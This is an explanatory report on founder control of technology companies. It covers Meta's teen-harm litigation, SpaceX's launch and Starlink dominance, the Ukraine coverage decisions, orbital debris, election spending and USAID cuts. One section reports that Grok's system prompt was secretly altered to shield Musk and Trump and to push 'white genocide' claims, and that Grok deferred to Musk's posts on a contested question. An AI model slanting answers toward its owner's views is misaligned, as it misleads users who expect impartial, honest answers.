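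The study also shows that fast rollout can make harm harder to detect, a problem the models leave out. Once every college had Facebook, researchers had no colleges without it left for comparison, so this method could not have detected a harm that took five years to appear.

### Are people better off when they leave?

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of American users $102 each to deactivate Facebook for four weeks in 2018. Deactivating freed up about an hour a day and improved reported well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. Several weeks after the experiment ended, they were still using Facebook about 22% less than the control group.

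A larger team that included Allcott ran a similar experiment before the 2020 US election, with about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,600 Instagram users. Six weeks without Facebook improved an index of people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations compared with a group that left for only a week. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations.

These effects are small, and the participants knew what the experiment was about, which may have influenced their answers. They were also adults willing to leave for money. In 2024, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments on social media and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch replied that he had included very short experiments, in which people may mostly have felt withdrawal, and that longer ones tend to show a benefit. Their criticism seems reasonable, though even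 the longer experiments last only weeks.

If the benefits of leaving these platforms are real, at least some of the harm to adults goes away quickly after they leave, unlike the harm from lead. Nobody has yet followed people who used the platforms heavily as children and then stopped, so we know much less about whether harms that begin at a sensitive age, such as eating disorders, also go away.

Paying one person to leave a platform also doesn't show what would happen if everyone left. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students about both cases. On average, the students wanted about $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks, and $47 to give up Instagram, if everyone else stayed. But they would pay about $28 to have themselves and other students at their university give up TikTok, and $10 for Instagram.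 About 64% of TikTok's users and 48% of Instagram's were worse off because the platform existed. The published version, by Bursztyn and colleagues (2025), also finds that users gain on the standard measure of welfare but lose once the measure includes the cost of being left out.

TikTok therefore fits the definition of lock-in among these students, since most of its users would prefer that everyone went without it, but none can bring that about by leaving alone. Evidence of this kind was missing for the QWERTY keyboard. The main weakness of this evidence is that few people know what their social life would be like if a platform disappeared. Some students may have been expressing disapproval of social media rather than a real preference, and a four-week break may appeal to people who would not want a permanent one.

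A slower rollout would not have removed this trap, because each person's reason for joining depends on how many friends have joined, not how quickly they joined. But it might have made the trap easier to avoid, since parents and schools can agree on a rule more easily while most children are not yet using a platform.

### How long has correction taken?

Instagram launched in 2010. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Facebook's own research had found that Instagram harmed some teenagers, especially girls. States sued in 2023, and Meta settled with 47 of them in August 2026, one week into a trial (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial over teen*). The public learned of the research eleven years after Instagram's launch, and the company agreed to major changes under legal pressure five years after that, while both steps took far longer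 with leaded petrol.

Meta agreed to check users' ages more strictly and to stop sending children notifications during school hours. It also accepted a two-hour daily limit for young users across Instagram and Facebook combined, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement with Meta to Protect Kids*. MLex (2026) reports that the company will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, plus $5 billion if other large platforms adopt the same changes. The guaranteed payments average about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue per year.

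Juries have also started to find against the companies. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a young woman, and awarded her $6 million. The day before, a New Mexico jury set a $375 million penalty in a case about children's mental health and safety. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame for social* (2026) quotes Meta's reply that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". Thousands of cases are pending, and in October Meta settled with two more teenagers around the start of the second Los Angeles trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

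These outcomes are better evidence about how quickly institutions respond than about how much harm the platforms did. Each jury verdict covers one person or one state. A company may settle because it fears losing, and Meta had told the court that penalties in the states' case could reach $1.4 trillion.

The law caused some of the delay. In 1996, eight years before Facebook existed, the US Congress passed a statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs had to build their cases around design features such as endless scrolling. This is the other half of the dilemma for governments, because a rule from the internet's early years became very hard to change.

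Governments can act faster once they decide to. In November 2024, Australia's parliament passed a law barring children under 16 from holding accounts on the main platforms, and it took effect on 10 December 2025. By mid-January, the online safety regulator reported that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Children may still be using the platforms, since they can borrow an account or lie about their age. The platforms had long set a minimum age of 13, but the two teenagers in the second Los Angeles case say they began using most of them at around nine.

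Software is also much easier to change than refineries. Meta can remove a feature from every phone in the world with an update, so the main obstacles to change were lost revenue, disputed evidence and each user's reluctance to leave while others stayed. The changes may also be easy to reverse. The Journal quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, who says children won't be safe until the protections are permanent and cover every platform.

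### Speed, the business model or Zuckerberg?

The evidence that speed caused the harm is weak. The harm that Braghieri and colleagues found happened during Facebook's slow phase, when it was spreading through the colleges. The survey data also came from those years, but the study appeared in a journal sixteen years after Facebook opened to the public. Waiting longer would not have helped much unless someone had studied the data sooner. Speed probably did more to make the harm last, because it removed the comparison group and brought almost every teenager's friends onto the platforms before parents or governments had reacted.

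The business model explains more about how the platforms developed. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so it earns more when people stay longer. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at the company, testified in the states' trial that Meta put profit ahead of safety and focused on how often and how long people used its products. But early Facebook carried little advertising and still seems to have harmed students. Comparing yourself with your peers can hurt even when no one profits from it, though a company that profits has a reason to encourage it.

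Comparing Facebook with other platforms gives some idea of how much depended on Zuckerberg. Snap's founders hold nearly all of its votes, while a hired executive runs YouTube. Twitter had one vote per share until Musk bought it in 2022, and no founder controlled it. All of them sold advertising and adopted endless feeds or autoplay, which suggests that Facebook would have had much the same features under different control. The comparison is rough because the companies copied each other, so Zuckerberg's choices may have shaped Facebook's rivals too.

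Zuckerberg's control shows more clearly in particular decisions. According to a complaint by Massachusetts, Instagram suspended filters that imitate cosmetic surgery in 2019, and several senior executives wanted to make the ban permanent. Zuckerberg overruled them in 2020, saying that people wanted the filters and that he had seen no data showing harm. In the 2026 settlement, Meta agreed to block teenagers from using what MLex calls "extreme makeup filters". If the complaint is accurate, Zuckerberg's decision kept filters of this kind available to teenagers for about six years after his executives tried to remove them. It is unclear how much harm the filters did in that time.

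Zuckerberg has also used his control to make changes even when they reduced use of Facebook. Early in 2018 he told investors that the site had begun showing fewer viral videos, which cut the time people spent on it by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5%. A chief executive who feared dismissal might not have risked that. No shareholder could have stopped Zuckerberg from accepting a similar loss to protect teenagers on Instagram.

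## What has founder control of spaceflight done so far?

Musk's voting power makes him at least as hard to overrule at SpaceX as Zuckerberg is at Meta. Teenagers can stop using Instagram, but armies and space agencies often have no good substitute for SpaceX's rockets and satellites. Musk can therefore decide matters that would normally be up to a government.

### How far ahead is SpaceX?

SpaceX made 165 of the world's 325 orbital launches in 2025 and carried 82% of the mass, according to BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review*. American rockets carried about 85% of the world's payload tonnage in 2025 and the same share so far in 2026, according to the running count on astronomer Jonathan McDowell's website, Jonathan's Space Pages. China's share this year is about 10% and Europe's is under 1%.

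Most SpaceX launches carry the company's own satellites, so these figures overstate its share of the market for outside customers. The satellites belong to Starlink, an internet network in low Earth orbit (up to about 2,000 km). On 28 November 2026, Starlink had 11,186 of the 16,931 active satellites, or 66%, according to azmth's *How many satellites are in orbit right now?* (2026).

Its closest American competitor is Amazon Leo, which passed 400 satellites in November (Jewett, 2026, *Arianespace Mission Takes Amazon Leo to More than 400 Satellites*). Amazon's licence originally required about 1,600 by July, and the company blamed the shortfall on a shortage of rockets. It had booked dozens of launches on the Vulcan rocket, which suffered an anomaly on its first flight for the network nine days before Amazon passed 400 satellites (Jewett, 2026, *ULA Vulcan Rocket Suffers Anomaly During First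 Amazon Leo Launch*). Amazon has also bought launches from SpaceX, its main competitor.

Blue Origin is a more independent rival in rockets. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, owns it and controls it even more completely than Musk controls SpaceX. A stronger Blue Origin would make the industry less concentrated, but a founder would control that company too.

### What has society gained?

The best-known gain is cheaper launches. SpaceX cites NASA's estimate that Falcon 9, its main rocket, cut the cost of reaching orbit from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram to about $2,700. The lower figure assumes a full rocket, so a customer who needs a whole Falcon 9 for a 5-tonne satellite pays closer to $14,000 per kilogram.

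SpaceX seems to have kept most of the savings from reusing rockets, as one would expect of a company with little competition. It first landed a Falcon 9 booster in 2015, and in 2020 one of its managers put the full cost of a launch with a reused booster at $28 million. But the list price rose from $62 million in 2016 to about $70 million in 2025, which is only a modest fall once adjusted for inflation. SpaceX can also launch its own Starlink satellites at cost, while operators of rival networks have to pay the full price.

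Launch companies now expect prices to rise. Russell (2026), in *The Era of Cheap, Price-Per-Kilo Launch is Over, Launchers Say*, reports that they are calling for a new pricing model as SpaceX winds down Falcon 9. The consultant Canales (2026), in *Every Constellation Is Now a Starship Derivative*, argues that rockets are now scarcer than money or radio spectrum, and that every satellite operator's schedule depends on Starship, SpaceX's next rocket.

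NASA also gained a way to fly its own astronauts. After it retired the Space Shuttle in 2011, it bought seats on Russian rockets for nine years, eventually paying about $90 million each. SpaceX took over in 2020, and NASA's inspector general estimated its price at roughly $55 million a seat. Boeing had won a larger contract for the same work, but in 2024 NASA judged its capsule too risky to bring home the two astronauts it had carried up, and they returned with SpaceX.

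The US government now relies heavily on SpaceX. In 2025 the company launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national security missions and all five of NASA's American crew and cargo missions to the International Space Station, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). In June 2025, during a public quarrel with President Trump, Musk announced that SpaceX would start decommissioning the capsule that carries the astronauts, but he withdrew the threat within hours.

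Starlink had about 10.3 million subscribers in March 2026, many of them in places where cables would cost too much. It also helps the US government coordinate recovery after hurricanes and wildfires. SpaceX aims to connect more than three billion people who lack internet access, but it has reached a very small fraction of them.

It is unclear how much of this would have happened without Musk. NASA deserves some of the credit, because it paid for part of Falcon 9's development and gave SpaceX a $1.6 billion contract in 2008, when the company was nearly bankrupt. But NASA estimated in 2011 that developing Falcon 9 in the traditional way would have cost about $4 billion, while SpaceX had spent around $300 million. The established launch companies had little reason to try anything similar while governments covered their costs.

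Bezos has put billions of dollars into Blue Origin, which he founded two years before Musk founded SpaceX. Blue Origin first reached orbit in January 2025, more than 16 years after SpaceX did. So founder control evidently isn't enough to produce cheap rockets, though Musk's willingness to keep going after three failed launches probably led to them years earlier.

### Who decided where Ukraine had internet?

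Just before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's army used. Two days later a Ukrainian minister asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink, and Musk replied within hours that it was active. Starlink soon carried much of the army's communications. In September 2022, Musk reportedly made two decisions about where it would work.

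Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk originally said that Musk had told engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near the Crimean coast as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because doing so would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his account, saying the Ukrainians had wrongly believed that coverage extended to Crimea. Musk later added that US sanctions barred service there and that he would have obeyed an order from the US president. An adviser to Ukraine's president said the Russian ships later fired missiles at Ukrainian cities.

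The second decision became public in July 2025, when Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake. Mediaite's *Elon Musk Killed Starlink Over Ukraine, Hurting a Counteroffensive Against Russia* identifies the engineer as Michael Nicolls, who reportedly told colleagues, "We have to do this." According to Brovko's summary in *Reuters*, staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, which disrupted drones, artillery and a plan to surround Russian troops in the town of Beryslav. RBC-Ukraine adds that the cut probably also affected Russian-controlled territory.

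| | Crimea | Kherson |
|---|---|---|
| Reported decision | Musk refused to switch coverage on | Musk ordered staff to switch coverage off |
| Main evidence | Musk's statements and Isaacson's corrected account | Three unnamed people familiar with the order |
| Response | Musk confirms the refusal | SpaceX called the report inaccurate, without saying what was wrong |
| Still unclear | Whether sanctions ruled out the service anyway | Musk's motive, the exact timing and how long the outage lasted |

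Some of the outages that autumn may have occurred because Ukrainian units advanced quickly beyond the area where SpaceX allowed coverage. SpaceX had restricted coverage near the front to prevent Russian troops from using it. That restriction would explain why soldiers lost their connection, but not the order that Reuters' sources describe.

If Reuters is right, the Kherson decision is much harder to defend than the Crimean one. A company may reasonably decline to help attack a nuclear power's fleet, but withdrawing a service in the middle of an operation endangers people who have planned around it. Governments also limit how their allies use the weapons they supply, and some American officials shared Musk's fear of escalation. But voters can remove a president who makes a bad decision, while nobody can dismiss Musk without his consent.

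The outage didn't change who held the territory for long. Ukraine had retaken Kherson city and the rest of the west bank of the Dnipro by 11 November 2022, according to Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022*. Any deaths the outage caused are a lasting harm, but nobody has published an estimate of them. Ukraine would have been much worse off without Starlink, so it is fairer to compare what happened with what the same network would have done under someone else's control.

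Musk has kept his power over Ukraine's coverage since the outage ended, and that power is domination even if he never uses it. In 2023 the Pentagon began paying for some of Ukraine's service under contract, which made that part less dependent on his goodwill. In March 2025 he promised never to turn off Ukraine's terminals, but said its front line would collapse if he did.

Several competing operators would reduce this harm, because Ukraine would need only one that was willing to serve it. Ukraine would still have to buy each network's terminals in advance, since a Starlink terminal doesn't work with other satellites. In 2022 the closest alternative, OneWeb, had an unfinished network and had just lost access to the Russian rockets that launched its satellites.

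### Are the shared orbits filling up?

When two satellites collide in low orbit, they typically hit at about 10 km a second and break into many fragments, each of which can hit something else. Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais warned in 1978 that in a crowded enough orbit, collisions would produce fragments faster than the thin upper atmosphere could drag them down. The amount of debris would then keep growing even if launches stopped. Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Orbital House of Cards* that this cascade takes decades to centuries to develop, although people often imagine it as a sudden chain reaction.

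The height of a collision largely determines how long its debris stays in orbit. According to NASA, debris below 600 km usually falls back to Earth within several years, while debris at 800 km can stay up for centuries and debris above 1,000 km for a thousand years or more. In September 2026 McDowell counted 35 catalogued pieces of debris in the lower part of low Earth orbit, where all the Starlink satellites are, and 9,198 in the upper part.

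SpaceX had little to do with the debris higher up. A large part of it came from a Chinese weapons test in 2007 and a 2009 collision between an American communications satellite and a dead Russian one. SpaceX also has a fairly good record of disposing of its satellites, with only 12 dead Starlinks in orbit by McDowell's count. In January 2026 Nicolls announced that SpaceX would lower about 4,400 satellites from 550 km to 480 km. When the Sun is quiet, a dead satellite would take four years or more to fall from the higher orbit, but only months from the lower one.

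The main danger at these heights is that operators might lose the ability to steer. Thiele and colleagues estimate how soon a collision could follow if every satellite stopped manoeuvring. For satellites of one kind in a thin shell around the Earth, the expected number of collisions per second is

½ × n² × A × v × V

where n is the number of satellites per unit of volume, A is the area within which a pass counts as a collision, v is their typical relative speed and V is the volume of the shell. Because n is squared, doubling the number of satellites in a shell makes collisions four times as frequent. Thiele and colleagues add up the shells, include debris and old rocket stages, and call the expected time to the first collision the CRASH Clock.

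| Date | Expected time to a possible collision | Chance within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 164 days | under 1% |
| June 2025 | 5.5 days | 17% |
| June 2025, counting only closer passes | 23 days | 4% |
| May 2026 | 2.5 days | 33% |

Most rows count any pass within 10 metres between two satellites as a possible collision, because a Starlink satellite with its solar panels spread is about 30 metres long. Some of those passes would be misses. With the shorter cutoff distances, the risk in 2025 was about a quarter as high, but it had still risen roughly thirtyfold since 2018.

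No major collision of this kind has happened since 2009, so for now the harm is mostly a risk. Starlink satellites made 148,696 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to November 2025, about one every 1.8 minutes. A strong solar storm could interrupt these manoeuvres by making satellites' positions uncertain by several kilometres. During the storm of May 2024, nearly half of all active satellites in low orbit had to manoeuvre within three days. Thiele and colleagues compare a major collision to the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. They say satellite operators could carry on working after a collision, but at greater risk.

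More competitors could easily make collisions more likely. If a rival put a network as large as Starlink into the same shell, the formula would give four times as many potential collisions. Half of them would be between satellites of different companies, which must tell each other their plans. Poor sharing of such plans was the main cause of the 2009 collision. In December 2025 Nicolls complained that a newly launched Chinese satellite had passed within 200 metres of a Starlink without coordination. In August 2024 a Chinese rocket broke into hundreds of pieces at around 800 km after delivering the first satellites of a planned rival to Starlink.

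A dominant operator also has an economic reason to take more care. SpaceX operates two-thirds of the active satellites, so it would suffer much of the damage from a debris cloud in low orbit, while a company with 1% of them would suffer very little. Competition would probably be safe only with traffic rules that bind every operator.

### Pollution and the night sky

SpaceX has much less reason to care about damage to people outside the industry. It designs its satellites to last about five years and then burn up in the atmosphere. McDowell estimates the total mass of the active Starlink satellites at about 6,100 tonnes, so at that rate roughly 1,200 tonnes would burn up each year.

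Spacecraft leave metal in the atmosphere when they burn up on re-entry. In 2023 Daniel Murphy and colleagues found aluminium and other metals from spacecraft in about 10% of the larger sulphuric acid particles in the stratosphere. Researchers don't yet know how much this pollution will affect the ozone layer or the climate. The particles should settle out over years or decades once spacecraft stop burning up in the atmosphere.

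Astronomers have also lost some observations. Satellites leave bright streaks across telescope images, and their electronics emit stray signals that radio telescopes pick up. After complaints about the first Starlinks in 2019, SpaceX made later ones less reflective. Alejandro Borlaff and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if companies launched all of the roughly 560,000 satellites they had planned, streaks would spoil around 40% of the Hubble telescope's images. The sky would mostly recover within a few years if companies stopped replacing satellites in low orbits, but astronomers can't go back and photograph a brief event that a streak has hidden.

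Several operators would probably cause more of both kinds of damage, because each would want its own full network. A law that made every operator pay for the damage would help more than splitting the same number of satellites among more owners.

The problem would be much larger if companies moved AI computing into orbit to use uninterrupted sunlight. SpaceX says it could deploy satellites for this from 2028 and eventually have "potentially millions" of them. In January 2026 it asked US regulators to allow up to one million, at heights between 500 and 2,000 km. Google also plans orbital data centres, through Project Suncatcher, and has booked a Blue Origin rocket to launch satellites for the project, according to Jewett's *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin* (2026).

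A million satellites would be about sixty times as many as operate today. Even if each weighed no more than a Starlink and SpaceX disposed of them in the same way, about 110,000 tonnes would burn up every year. A collision at 1,500 km, the upper end of the planned range, would leave debris for a thousand years or more. That would clearly be lasting harm, but regulators can still prevent it simply by refusing permission for the higher orbits. The constellation may never reach this size, since it depends on Starship, which had flown 12 tests by June 2026 but had not delivered a payload to orbit.

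### Who would govern a settlement on Mars?

SpaceX's stated mission includes building cities on other planets. Since 2020, Starlink's terms of service have asked customers to recognise Mars as a "free planet" and to agree that "no Earth-based government has authority or sovereignty over Martian activities". Settlers would later establish "self-governing principles" for resolving disputes. The terms apply ordinary American law to the Moon.

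The clause has little legal force against the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, because a contract between a company and its customers can't cancel a country's duties under the treaty. The United States and more than 110 other countries have joined it. Article II forbids any nation to claim territory in space, so the clause is correct that no government owns Mars. But Article VI makes each country responsible for what its citizens and companies do in space, and requires it to authorise and continually supervise those activities. Under Article VIII, a country also keeps jurisdiction over the spacecraft it has registered and the people on board.

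A government would find it hard to supervise a Mars settlement that it could reach only on SpaceX's rockets. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell has argued that whoever controls the air supply there could easily become a tyrant. Settlers could leave only about every 26 months, when Earth and Mars were in the right positions, and only if SpaceX had room for them. United Fruit gave its workers schools and hospitals largely because they could take other jobs, which settlers on Mars would not have.

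SpaceX already has a small company town on Earth. In May 2025, residents near its Texas launch site voted to create the city of Starbase. Most of them worked for SpaceX or were related to someone who did, and a SpaceX vice-president became the city's first mayor. The state and federal governments still have authority over Starbase, and anyone who dislikes it can leave.

Nobody lives on Mars, so company rule there has not harmed anyone. Governments would give up very little by agreeing on settlers' rights now, while a settlement that had run itself for decades might refuse new rules. Competing transport companies would help settlers who could leave with either one, but having two isolated settlements, each with its own air supplier, would give settlers hardly any more freedom. The Outer Space Treaty leaves supervision mainly to the United States, which would have to discipline the company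 that launches most US military satellites.

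## How does control of a technology become political power, and is that a harm in itself?

The US government's dependence on SpaceX gives Musk political power, but founders can also gain it by funding election campaigns, influencing what voters read or taking a job in government. Much of the evidence concerns Musk because he has done all three since 2022.

### Can founders buy elections?

*'I've done enough'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Musk gave $474 million in the 2026 US midterm elections, a record for a donor who wasn't on the ballot. More than $200 million of his money went into the Texas Senate race, according to *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026). Ken Paxton, the Republican he backed, lost by about 10 points in a state that Trump had carried easily two years earlier. Republicans did badly nationwide, so Paxton might have lost by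 more without the money.

Leaders of AI companies funded both sides of a fight over regulation. Their money went mainly to super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light national regulation that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and that the company gave millions more to a linked non-profit on condition that none of it was spent on elections. That condition matters less if the gift frees other money for campaigning.

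Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat, where Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's law on frontier AI, was running. Fortune (2026) counts $19 million spent for him and $8 million against. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and who told both camps, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". So Leading the Future, which had paid to defeat Bores, probably did not get a friendlier member of Congress.

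Success rates for this kind of spending are misleading, because a group can raise its rate by backing candidates who are sure to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows this for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that the AI groups copied. Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive general-election races called by the next morning. Crypto groups did better in primaries, where about 64% of their spending on competitive races backed winners. Fewer people vote in primaries, and those who do can't rely on party labels to choose.

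In *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (Gioino, 2026), the forecaster Logan Phillips says that outside spending has long been a poor predictor of election results, while donations from ordinary individuals predict them well. People give to candidates they already like, so this doesn't show that small donations win elections.

Money can also buy influence without changing who wins. In a 2016 experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local people who had donated to campaigns. It told about a third of the offices, chosen at random, that these people were donors. Members of Congress and senior staff in those offices were three to four times as likely to attend as those in the other offices. A legislator may also drop a bill for fear of a well-funded opponent, which election results would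 not show. The losses of 2026 probably weakened that fear.

### Whose preferences become law?

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure influence directly in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to US policy between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether each change happened within four years. They then estimated how much the outcome depended on the views of middle-income people (a coefficient of 0.03), affluent people at the 90th income percentile (0.76) and interest groups (0.56). Middle-income support seemed to make almost no difference once the other two were taken into account. When a fifth of affluent people favoured a change, it happened about 18% of the time, compared with 45% when four-fifths did.

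The main difficulty is that the two income groups usually want the same things. Their preferences had a correlation of 0.78, which by itself makes the estimate of each group's influence about 1.6 times as uncertain as if their views were unrelated. In 2015, Omar Bashir used simulations to show that this kind of regression can miss real influence by the middle class. The model also explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

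In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien took the simpler approach of counting how often each group got its way. Majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. With so few cases, the true figure for the rich could be from about 46% to 60%. Peter Enns added that even when the groups differ on how much they support each policy, they often rank the policies similarly, so a government that followed either group would adopt much the same policies.

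Gilens replied that this is "democracy by coincidence", in which ordinary people get what they want only because richer people happen to want it too. The critics have shown that the rich win far less often than the headline coefficients suggest, but not that the middle class would still get its way if the two groups' interests differed.

We can learn little about founders from either side's data. A household at the 90th percentile had an income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, which is typical of a successful professional and far below that of a founder like Musk. The data also end eight years before the court decisions that led to super PACs.

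### What does X's feed do to its users' politics?

Owning a platform might be a cheaper way to influence voters than buying advertisements. X offers a chronological feed, which contains posts from accounts the user follows, and an algorithmic feed, which adds and reorders posts. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of these feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The researchers paid participants to stay on their assigned feed, so they did not need X's cooperation. About three-quarters of the participants had already been using the algorithmic feed.

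| Result after seven weeks | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithmic | Algorithmic throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of policy priorities typical of Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Find the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lack a positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
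| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's views to the right by 0.12 standard deviations across all the questions on policy and current events, but switching it off had no detectable effect. Party loyalty and dislike of the other party did not change measurably, and Democrats' views hardly moved. The result depends on the roughly 1,200 people who started on the chronological feed, so the exact sizes are uncertain. The rise in Republican priorities, for example, could be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7 percentage points.

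Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the effect persists because people keep following the accounts that the algorithm introduced them to. There is good evidence for this mechanism. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts. But nobody turned the algorithm off again for these people and then measured their views. The researchers infer persistence from a different group, whose views didn't change when they left the algorithm. Those users may have kept the effects of earlier exposure, or the algorithm may never have affected them much. The results in the table slightly support persistence, since long-standing users of the algorithm closely resemble people who had just switched to it, but the two groups also differ in age, education and probably temperament.

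The experiment is weaker evidence about Musk himself. Twitter's own study, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), found that its algorithm favoured the mainstream right over the mainstream left in six of seven countries before he owned the company. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* suggests this may be because Democrats reply to posts that annoy them, and the algorithm treats those replies as interest and shows them more of the same. Walter Quattrociocchi, an expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), also thinks the political effect may be a by-product of competing for attention.

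An owner can still change the ranking on purpose. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter's engineers had multiplied the reach of Musk's posts by 1,000 after one of his posts about the Super Bowl got fewer views than one by President Biden. The experiment shows that a feed can move opinion, and this episode suggests that Musk faced few checks on changing Twitter's feed.

### Who decides what Grok says?

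An owner's influence may be harder to notice in a chatbot than in a feed, because a chatbot gives one answer while a feed shows many posts. Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, had several revealing failures in 2025.

In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt, the instructions it receives before each conversation, included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. xAI said an employee had made the change without permission. In the early hours of 14 May, somebody changed the prompt again, and Grok began talking about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Musk had made similar claims. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), the company said the second change had bypassed its review process and promised new checks. Engadget's *Grok kept talking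 about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that xAI didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. There is no public evidence that Musk ordered either change.

The July episode had a different cause. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking the newly released Grok 4 which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. It searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict, then answered "Israel". Another user got "Palestine" after Grok searched for its own earlier statements. Willison found nothing in the system prompt about Musk's opinions. His best guess was that Grok looked them up because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave much the same explanation and added an instruction to ignore Musk's stated beliefs. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that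 deferring to him was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI".

After the May episode, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts. Outsiders can now spot crude instructions like those from February and May, but reading the prompt would not have revealed the July behaviour, which came from the model's training. Users noticed all three failures within days because they were clumsy. A slight, consistent lean towards an owner's views would be much harder to find. Nobody has measured whether these episodes changed anyone's mind.

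### Musk's job in government

Musk spent about $290 million on the 2024 elections, mostly to help Trump. Trump then put him in charge of cutting government spending through a new body, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). DOGE's best-known target was USAID, which ran most American foreign aid.

Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign aid on 20 January 2025. Within two weeks Musk's team had entered USAID's computer systems and locked staff out, and Musk wrote that he had spent the weekend "feeding USAID into the wood chipper". In March the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced that 83% of the agency's programmes were over. USAID formally stopped running aid on 1 July.

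The largest estimate of the resulting deaths comes from a study in *The Lancet* by Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025). They compared death rates in 133 countries between 2001 and 2021 with how much USAID money each country received per person, adjusting for income, health spending and other differences. Heavy funding was associated with 15% fewer deaths overall and 32% fewer among children under five. They projected about 14 million extra deaths by 2030 if 83% of the money disappeared (range 8 to 20 million), including about 4.5 million young children.

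The projection depends heavily on that 15%. If aid cut deaths by 15%, a heavily funded country that had 100 deaths would have had about 118 without the aid. If the true effect were 8%, it would have had about 109, and the projected toll would be about half as large. Countries that received a lot from USAID often received a lot from other donors too, and some were recovering from wars, so some of the improvement that the comparison attributes to USAID may have had other causes.

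Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development instead multiplied spending on each kind of programme by an estimate of the lives it saves per dollar. They estimated that all American aid saves about 3.3 million lives a year, while the *Lancet* study implies about 4.4 million for USAID alone. They later estimated that lower spending in 2025 had caused between 500,000 and 1 million deaths. Brooke Nichols of Boston University, using a running model, estimated about 600,000 deaths by November 2025. These two estimates agree fairly well, but they share some assumptions, including that little money from elsewhere would replace what was lost. Some governments did provide more money, including Nigeria, which added $200 million to its health budget.

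Rubio's claim to Congress in May 2025 that nobody had died because of the cuts is very hard to believe, because the programmes supplied HIV drugs and treatment for starving children. But every large estimate of the deaths comes from a model rather than a count. The cuts also ended American funding for the Demographic and Health Surveys, which many poor countries rely on to measure child deaths, so the true number may never be clear.

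### Was it Musk or the president?

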